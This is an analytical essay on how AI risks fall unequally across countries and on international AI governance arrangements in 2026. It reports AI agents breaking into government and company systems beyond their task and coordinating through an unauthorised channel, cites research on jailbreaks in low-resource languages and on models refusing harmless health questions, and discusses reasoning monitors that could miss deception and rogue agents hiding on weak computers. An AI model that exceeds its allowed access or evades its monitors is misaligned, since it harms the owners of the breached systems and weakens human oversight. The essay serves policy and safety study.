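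Once a danger is on the list, engineers design tasks to test for it. They ask a model to solve problems from laboratory work, attack practice computer networks, or carry out pieces of machine-learning research. These tasks measure what the model can do. Disaster researchers call this the hazard, and treat it as only one part of risk. The others are exposure, meaning who is in the way, and vulnerability, meaning how badly they would suffer. A company that tests only its model measures neither. Earthquakes of similar strength can do very different amounts of harm, depending partly on the buildings. One in Haiti in January 2010 killed at least 100,000 people, while one of about the same strength near Christchurch, New Zealand, that September killed nobody directly.

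### Safety in languages other than English

Researchers have measured language differences better than any other part of unequal exposure. Companies use mostly English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training carries over imperfectly to other languages.

Facebook's failure in Myanmar was an early warning of what can go wrong when a company has millions of users in a country but few moderators who speak the language. In early 2015, according to a later Reuters investigation, only two people reviewing Facebook posts could speak Burmese. Hate speech against the Rohingya minority spread on the site, and from August 2017 more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence. The army drove the Rohingya out, and better moderation might not have prevented that.

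In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach gave GPT-4 the same 520 harmful requests in a dozen languages besides English.

| Language | Harmful requests GPT-4 answered |
|---|---|
| English | 1% |
| Chinese | 3% |
| Hindi | 7% |
| Bengali | 13% |
| Guarani | 16% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43% |
| Zulu | 53% |

The Scottish Gaelic figure suggests that the gap has more to do with how much text a language has online than with how rich its speakers are. The two often go together, though, and far more people speak Zulu than Gaelic.

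People who mean no harm can also be exposed to dangerous answers. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Yue Deng and colleagues separated deliberate misuse from cases in which an ordinary user might get a dangerous answer by accident. In the accidental cases, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in languages with little online text as in languages with a lot.

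A low rate of harmful answers does not always mean that a model's safety training is working. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found in *The Language Barrier* (2024) that models also gave more irrelevant answers in less common languages, so some apparent refusals were misunderstandings. This accidental protection will weaken as models learn the languages better. They also found that extra safety training in these languages helped little, and traced the problem to the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If they are right, a company cannot make its model safe in Zulu by adding a few thousand examples at the end of training.

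Few researchers work on the problem. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong and other colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. The gap between work on English and other languages grew over those years, and even Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared roughly a tenth as often as English. Many of the English papers didn't mention which language they studied.

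The best models have since closed much of the gap for plainly harmful requests in widely spoken languages. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to over 99% of such requests in each language tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but none of the languages was African. In a 2025 exercise that Singapore led and Kenya joined, the network of AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. Safeguards were generally only a little weaker in the other languages than in English, but both models were open-weight systems from 2024, well behind today's best models.

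Harder questions still produce large differences between languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten leading models in twelve South Asian languages, with questions about subjects such as caste, religion and health. Safety ratings for the same question agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models also refused harmless questions. A woman who asks about contraception in Odia and gets no answer is worse served than someone who asks in English and gets one. Nobody has comparable figures for most of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, so it is too early to say that the gap has closed there.

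### The Australian intrusion

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble finding the answer and got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

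According to all the official accounts, the agent reached no individual's medical records, but the accounts differ on other points. Some details come from Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a transcript of Anthony Albanese's announcement, and from Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), which quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Gibson (2026) reproduces much of the apology in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

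| Account | What the agent did | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's email, 10 September | Read parts of internal files and settings; wrote a small test file | No evidence of access |
| Albanese, 24 September | Reached public and non-public files; wrote files to a server | Not mentioned |
| Marles, 24 September | Reached aggregated statistics; did not compromise the system "in any way" | Not mentioned |
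| OpenAI's apology, 28 September | Ran commands; retrieved internal files and statistics; wrote files | Retrieved |

The last account is the most detailed and the least flattering to the company that wrote it, so it deserves the most weight. It is hard to reconcile with Marles's reassurance, although he was right that the damage was fairly minor.

Documents the government later gave to parliament show where the delays occurred. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent entered the site early on 19 June, Canberra time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. It waited at least another 29 days before emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia noticed the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's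 office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Albanese told the public on 24 September, almost fourteen weeks after the intrusion.

OpenAI caused most, but not all, of this delay. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, so officials were slow to see why an accident caused by an American company's software mattered beyond the computer department. It predicts more such incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

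By the time of a hearing in Sydney in October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. At some of the Australian sites, such as the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, the agents seem to have obtained only public material. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have found out by itself.

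The best-known of the other cases was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Görgen reports that the agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that an outside laboratory, Transluce, found this before OpenAI did. The United States and other countries are therefore both exposed to these failures.

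None of these cases was a full loss of control, since OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time if it had been watching closely enough. But they were cases of misalignment, and who the victim was depended largely on chance. OpenAI drew its research tasks from a broad range of subjects, and one happened to be about skin medicine in Victoria. A question about malaria spending in Zambia could have sent the same model to a ministry in Lusaka.

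### Defences against the same failure

Australia's signals intelligence agency joined the investigation, Services Australia runs a round-the-clock security centre, and Albanese could speak to Sam Altman directly. Few African or Latin American leaders could count on all three. Even so, a 2024 national audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, had found that Services Australia was not well placed to recover from a significant incident. After the breach, the government ordered an urgent review of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

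National income is only a rough guide to cyber defence. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put 46 countries in the top group of its 2024 cybersecurity index, including Australia and the United States but also Bangladesh, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania. But countries score well on the index mostly for having laws, agencies and plans, and Australia did not notice the agent despite being in the top group.

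Costa Rica's experience gives a better idea of what a serious attack can do to a smaller country. In 2022 criminals disabled its finance ministry's systems, and the president declared a national emergency. A second attack forced the public health service to turn off its digital records, and patients missed more than 30,000 appointments in the first week. The United States later gave Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its defences. According to Information Age, OpenAI now spends more than $500,000 a day looking for past incidents involving its own agents, which adds up to $25 million in about fifty days.

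Rich countries suffer such attacks too. In 2021, criminals crippled Ireland's health service, which took about four months to recover fully. The least digital places are in one respect the safest, because an agent can't break into a clinic's paper records. The most exposed are probably countries that have moved essential services online faster than they have learned to protect them. Kenya put more than 5,000 government services on a single portal, and an attack in July 2023 disrupted many of them, along with some mobile payments.

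Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. That is sound advice, since criminals will use AI agents too. But if Zambia's government followed it, it would have to pay for protection against tests that a San Francisco company chose to run.

Every frontier company tests for biological risks, and the harm these could do in each country depends partly on its public health capacity. If someone used AI to help make a new virus, the outbreak could begin anywhere, but some countries would get treatment later than others. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters of people in rich ones. Africa still makes only around 1% of the vaccines it uses. Poverty alone did not determine death rates, however. Peru, a middle-income country, recorded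 the world's highest COVID-19 death rate. Many poorer African countries have young populations, which COVID-19 was less likely to kill, but their youth would not protect them from an engineered virus that killed the young.

Trust is another part of public health that biological tests leave out. Segun and colleagues recall that during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, rumours led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers. A company can measure whether its model helps a biologist make a pathogen, but neither the usual tests for biology nor those for manipulation cover whether the model could write persuasive rumours in Swahili or Lingala during an outbreak.

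Countries that depend on foreign systems are also exposed to those systems' failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines on several continents. China was largely unaffected, because few Chinese organisations used the product. A country that buys its AI from one American company would share that company's failures in the same way, and would have little say in how fast the company fixed them. The Australian review recommends encouraging frontier companies to set up research and training in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. Most countries could not match such an offer, because they lack Australia's combination of land, electricity and American goodwill.

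### If nobody can regain control

The people who most fear superintelligence answer that a better hospital or a well-run security centre would not stop a system that could defeat the American armed forces. If it killed everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, people in Sydney and Lusaka would die alike, and the time spent comparing their defences would have been better spent preventing anyone from building it.

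This argument is right about the final outcome, and it is stronger for superintelligence than for most other catastrophes. After a nuclear war, islands far from the fighting might still grow enough food, and Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson rated Australia and New Zealand among the most likely to do so in a 2022 study. Distance would help little against a superintelligence that could look for survivors. An extra dollar for Zambian cyber defence does almost nothing to reduce this danger, and anyone who thinks the danger is likely and close has good reason to spend the dollar on alignment or limiting training instead.

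But people could also lose control slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people's influence might shrink as companies and governments came to need their work, votes and consent less. If that happened, citizens of a country that rents its AI from abroad could become unable to change a decision years before Americans did, because their country has less influence over the AI to begin with.

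Some of the unequal weaknesses also affect the risk of losing control of AI. Developers increasingly rely on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. In early 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's o1 sometimes reasoned in Chinese after being asked a question in English. A monitor that works well only in English could miss those signs in another language, and the consequences would not be limited to people who speak it.

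An escaped AI system could also use poorly defended computers to make money or to hide. They would be less useful if it wanted to make itself more intelligent, since that probably takes a great many advanced chips, most of which are in the United States and China. Better security in the rest of the world would therefore help contain a fairly weak rogue agent, but it could not replace security at the largest data centres.

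Dependence may be the most important link between the two problems. Suppose a company finds signs of deception in a model that hospitals in thirty countries use every day. Switching it off is the safe choice for the world, but patients would suffer most in places with no other system and too few doctors to manage without one. The company would therefore have a humane reason, as well as a commercial one, to wait for better evidence. If those hospitals had a backup, it would be easier to switch the model off while that was still possible.

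## Whether wider participation produces better rules

An AI agent that escapes from a test could end up in any country's computers, but that alone doesn't mean every country should help write the rules. Rules can be better because they make a catastrophe less likely or because they are fairer to the people they affect. Including more governments usually makes rules fairer. The dispute is mostly about safety, since each additional government may contribute information and have more reason to comply, but may also raise objections and cause delay. The arrangements of 2026 offer an early test because they range from a two-member group to a forum open to every UN member.

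### The September meetings in New York

At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements. Only five delegations had done so four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. ChatGPT came out two months after that earlier debate, so much of the increase reflects the spread of the technology. Speakers who mention AI also don't necessarily want rules for it. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, describes African, Asian and Latin American leaders asking for a larger role, while Trump dismissed concern about AI's risks as a "hoax".

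France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September, called a meeting on the 23rd about the risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council had discussed AI before, but never these dangers specifically. The invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, expected two Chinese companies as well, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists neither among the speakers. The only companies the Council heard from were therefore based in the United States.

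Sam Altman of OpenAI conceded part of the critics' case. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for fast, accurate incident-reporting systems. Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare break-in the same day, and Görgen points out that OpenAI had left the break-in off the list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol.

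Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He also wants governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to build biological weapons.

The United States opposed new international controls. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios said he wanted allies and partners to share in AI's benefits, but he did not offer them a role in setting limits on it.

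China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China also wanted more cooperation on open-source AI and public oversight of technology companies. In November, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" (China News Service). China had by then agreed to an AI incident channel with only two members.

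The Democratic Republic of Congo and Liberia both spoke as elected members of the Council and made quite different arguments. Congo's was mainly about fairness. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that poorer countries must be more than "mere users" of other people's technology, Dunya News reports. She objected to receiving standards that those countries had not adequately helped to write, and warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades.

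Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, was more concerned with safety. "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe," he said. Brown argued that any technology affecting war and sovereignty is the Council's business, and that it should prepare common defences before a collapse. He warned against too much regulation as well as too little. His argument does not depend on Liberia having an economic interest in AI.

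Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any international dialogue should be inclusive and work by consensus. Consensus lets any participant block the result, so a government may support the widest possible participation because it doesn't want rules.

### Who belongs, and who hears of an incident

The "morally binding" pact that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September had the narrowest participation. According to Görgen, its main recommendations are that companies apply internal controls while they train models, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained that this committee is each company's own board. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences"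 for breaking the pact but didn't say what they would be. Trump, who also signed it, suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but didn't name its members or specify its powers.

The UN's scientific panel has forty experts who serve as individuals. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. No more than two may share a nationality, and one of the two chairs must come from a developing country. The panel summarises evidence but cannot prescribe policy. Its companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments. The UN launched it in New York in September 2025 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*) and held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

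| Arrangement | Members | Subject | Legal force | Who must hear of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pact | Heads of large American technology companies | Controls in training, intrusions, audits | None | The company's own board, through an auditor |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Serious AI incidents, not yet defined in public | A political promise | The other government |
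| UN scientific panel | Forty experts | Evidence on non-military AI | None | Nobody |
| Global Dialogue | Every UN member | Governance of non-military AI | None | Nobody |

None of these arrangements requires anyone to warn a third country. The difficulty of getting 193 governments to agree on anything demanding doesn't fully explain the UN bodies' weakness, since the White House pact involved a single government and its own companies and is no easier to enforce. The strongest duty to report incidents is in the EU's AI Act, which needed the support of a majority of 27 countries as well as the European Parliament. Unlike the UN bodies and the White House pact, the EU has courts and a commission that can impose fines, and its members agreed to obey them long before AI was a widespread concern.

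### One channel with two names

Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The White House described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council described a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the term doesn't appear in the Chinese announcement.

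The difference in wording could affect which incidents have to be reported. If "super intelligence" means whatever US law calls AI, as it does in Trump's executive order, both texts cover the same incidents. If it has its usual meaning, perhaps no system in use today could cause an incident that either side would have to report.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first round of talks took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, which is an odd setting for talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American official speaking on the subject. Including AI in the trade negotiations gives the talks regular meetings and senior officials, but it also lets a negotiator trade a concession on safety for one on tariffs.

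Both governments promised another round of talks in November. Early that month, Bessent said they were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date or said who would staff the line, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning.

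Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

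The leaders discussed AI in November, but it isn't clear whether officials held the promised round of talks. Neither government appears to have published an account of one, or the text of any guardrails.

A hotline has limited value without agreed criteria. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of accidents that could set off a nuclear weapon. A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

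### An intrusion in Zambia

Suppose an American company tests an agent by asking it to research malaria spending, and the agent gets into the computers of Zambia's medicines agency. While looking for figures, it overwrites delivery records, and some rural clinics run out of malaria drugs for three weeks. Zambia has no frontier AI company, but its government needs to find out what happened, make sure the agent is out of its systems and recover the cost.

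The White House pact might have prevented the intrusion, if the company's new team had done its job. Prevention would have been worth more to Zambia than any help afterwards. If the team had failed, an auditor might have discovered the intrusion and told the company's board, but the board would not have had to tell Zambia, or even the US government.

Under the US–China channel, Washington might decide the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing. Chinese officials could then know about the break-in before the Zambian government did. Zambia could still benefit if the same agent was attacking computers in many countries, because an early exchange between the two governments might help them stop it.

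The scientific panel could publish an account of the incident. In September it issued a brief on AI agents that described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A similar brief would help Zambia if the company disputed the facts, but the panel can't make a company hand over its records. At the Global Dialogue's next meeting, in New York in 2027, a Zambian minister could raise the case in front of every other government, but the company would not have to reply.

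Zambia could also take the dispute to the Security Council, as any UN member may. Congo or Liberia might support a fellow African country, but the United States could veto any decision.

The Paris Call comes closer to what Zambia needs because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. But they recognised the value of prompt warnings without promising to give them. The Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organisation would be more useful if the agent were Chinese and Zambia were a member, because China could then ask its own company for answers.

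A Californian court might do more than any of these. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's anti-hacking law. Such laws mostly cover people who knowingly break into computers, so a company could argue that it never meant its agent to break in. If the court rejected that defence, Zambia would have a way to seek compensation without anyone's diplomatic support.

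An older agreement, the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, is a model for a better arrangement. It requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify any state that the accident may physically affect, whether or not that state has reactors. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after detectors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Governments at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the convention by September, and it took effect in October.

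The convention took five months and involved dozens of governments, so a large group can move quickly when the duty is narrow and a recent disaster has made the need clear. An AI version would have to define an incident, as Bengio asked, and require companies to tell their governments promptly. The United States would not have to slow its AI development or accept a world regulator, so this is one of the easier demands for Zambia to press, although Washington might still see it as the start of the drift that Kratsios warned about.

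### How the Montreal Protocol won over poorer countries

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is probably the best precedent for the claim that inclusion improves safety. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols. Rich countries had made and used most of these chemicals. The first version required those countries to halve their use by the end of the century and gave poorer countries with low consumption an extra ten years.

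China and India initially stayed out of the treaty. Both expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator, and neither wanted to pay foreign companies for the substitutes. Together they could have undone much of what the treaty achieved. At a meeting in London in 1990, members agreed to eliminate CFCs altogether and created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching for poorer countries. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

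The fund has provided more than $4 billion, and its rules matter as much as its size. Seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on its executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group. The donors can't outvote the recipients, so a poorer country's claim on the money is much firmer than its claim would be on the share of AI's wealth that Scott Alexander calls a "nice gesture" in describing Plan A.

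The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out by restricting members' trade in CFCs with them. This gave even reluctant governments a reason to join, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the fund. But the 1990 changes clearly show that giving poorer countries a say changed the rules, and the result was safer for everyone. Every UN member eventually joined, and members have eliminated about 99% of the controlled chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

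Membership in the Montreal Protocol did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Air sampling cannot detect a secret AI training run, so an AI agreement would need inspectors or reliable records of where the chips are.

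The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails most seriously on the extra time given to poorer countries. CFCs do harm in proportion to the amount released, so ten more years of modest use in India made only a small difference. A single uncontrollable superintelligence could be enough for a catastrophe, so a ten-year exemption for any country would defeat the treaty's purpose. Poorer countries could reasonably have more time to set up regulators or file reports, but the ban on building superintelligence would have to apply to them from the start.

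The funds are easier to copy. Rich countries could pay for computing power, safety tests and backup systems in countries that accept the limits. CFCs also had workable substitutes by 1990, and existing AI models can similarly do many of the jobs for which a clinic or school would want a more powerful one. The comparison is weaker for companies' incentives. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, could expect to sell the replacements, whereas a company that gives up superintelligence may have nothing comparable to sell.

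### What the climate panel gained and lost

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has compared the AI debate with the climate debate, and says developing countries should have an equal voice in both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the obvious model for the UN's AI panel. Scientists write its reports, and its 195 member governments then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. Each government has then in effect accepted the findings, which makes them harder to dispute later. The first report, in 1990, helped governments negotiate the 1992 UN climate convention.

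Broad membership has also changed what the IPCC says. In a report from the mid-1990s, economists estimated the cost of climate change partly by putting a price on lives. They based the price on what people could pay to avoid danger, so a death in a rich country counted for about fifteen times as much as one in the poorest countries. Indian officials and others objected. The economists kept their chapter, but governments insisted on a summary saying there was no agreement on how to value or add up lives across countries. OpenAI's threshold for severe economic harm raises a similar problem because it is set in dollars, and no poorer country's government had a chance to object to it.

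Wider participation takes more time and makes the language less pointed. The sixth round of IPCC reports took from 2015 to 2023. In those years, AI went from beating a professional at the board game Go to ChatGPT. In 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from one IPCC summary, because some middle-income countries feared that rivals would use them in negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Agreement on the science also didn't guarantee action, and global carbon dioxide emissions are still well above their 1990 level.

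The AI panel avoids the worst of the delay because governments don't approve its wording. Its brief on misaligned agents came out about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is unusually fast for a UN body. But the panel also gives up the IPCC's main advantage, which is that governments have accepted the findings they helped approve. The United States, which has the most frontier companies, even voted against the panel's membership. The panel can inform a Zambian minister about AI developments, but it will have a harder time persuading an American official who doesn't welcome its findings.

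A mixed procedure might work better, in which the panel publishes urgent briefs on its own and asks governments to approve a short list of findings once a year. The panel could begin with Bengio's definition of an incident, because several other proposals depend on it.

### The advantage of small groups

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space is a good precedent for supporters of small negotiating groups. After years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text in Moscow in less than two weeks, then opened it to all countries. More than a hundred signed within months. The negotiations would probably have taken far longer if all of those countries had taken part.

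The UN has been slower on AI. Trump and Xi settled on their channel during a three-day visit, while governments at the UN took seventeen months to set up a scientific panel. They called for it in September 2024, created it in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026. The Stimson Center complained in 2025 that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams".

But Washington and Beijing quickly agreed to open a channel and then took much longer to say what they would discuss through it. The 1963 test ban negotiators also saved time by leaving out the hardest part, underground tests, because they couldn't agree on how to inspect for them. Countries didn't adopt a treaty against all nuclear explosions until 1996, and it still isn't in force. The 1963 treaty needed no inspectors because distant detectors could pick up fallout from tests in the atmosphere. A limit on AI training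 would probably need inspectors from the start, and two governments that distrust each other may take as long to agree on inspections as a larger group would.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested bombs in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. The treaty still did a great deal of good, because it bound the two countries with by far the largest arsenals and so stopped most of the fallout. Such gaps would do more harm in a deal on superintelligence if a third country could build it. For now that seems unlikely, so the argument for limiting a deal to a small group of countries is strongest in the next year or two.

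### What outsiders can do

A government that had no part in writing a rule can weaken it by offering a refuge to those who want to avoid it. Shipping provides an example. In 1959 a new UN shipping organisation elected a safety committee. The organisation's charter required the committee to include the eight largest ship-owning nations. Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth, mostly because foreign owners registered ships there to avoid taxes and labour laws at home. The traditional maritime powers kept both countries off the committee. In 1960 the International Court of Justice advised that their exclusion broke the charter.

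Liberia has one of the two largest ship registries in the world, so safety rules that it ignored would miss a large share of ships. Including Liberia in rule-making was only part of the solution. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports because too many countries were failing to enforce the rules on ships registered with them. Participation in AI rules would also work better with outside checks, such as barring products from a large market if their developers broke the rules.

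A frontier company can't yet escape regulation just by registering a training run in a country such as Liberia, because the run needs electricity and a great many chips. The countries that could soon offer a refuge are those with large data centres or the money to build them, such as the United Arab Emirates, India and Malaysia. The United States and China therefore have a practical reason to involve these countries early, whatever they think about fairness. The argument that excluded countries could undermine the rules is much less convincing for Zambia, which couldn't host a frontier training run.

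Zambia would contribute to safety by providing information. Outsiders discovered some of the 2026 intrusions before OpenAI did. The first sign of the next escaped agent could be a strange log entry at a ministry in Lusaka or La Paz. IT staff there are more likely to report it if they share a common definition of an incident, know whom to contact and expect a reply.
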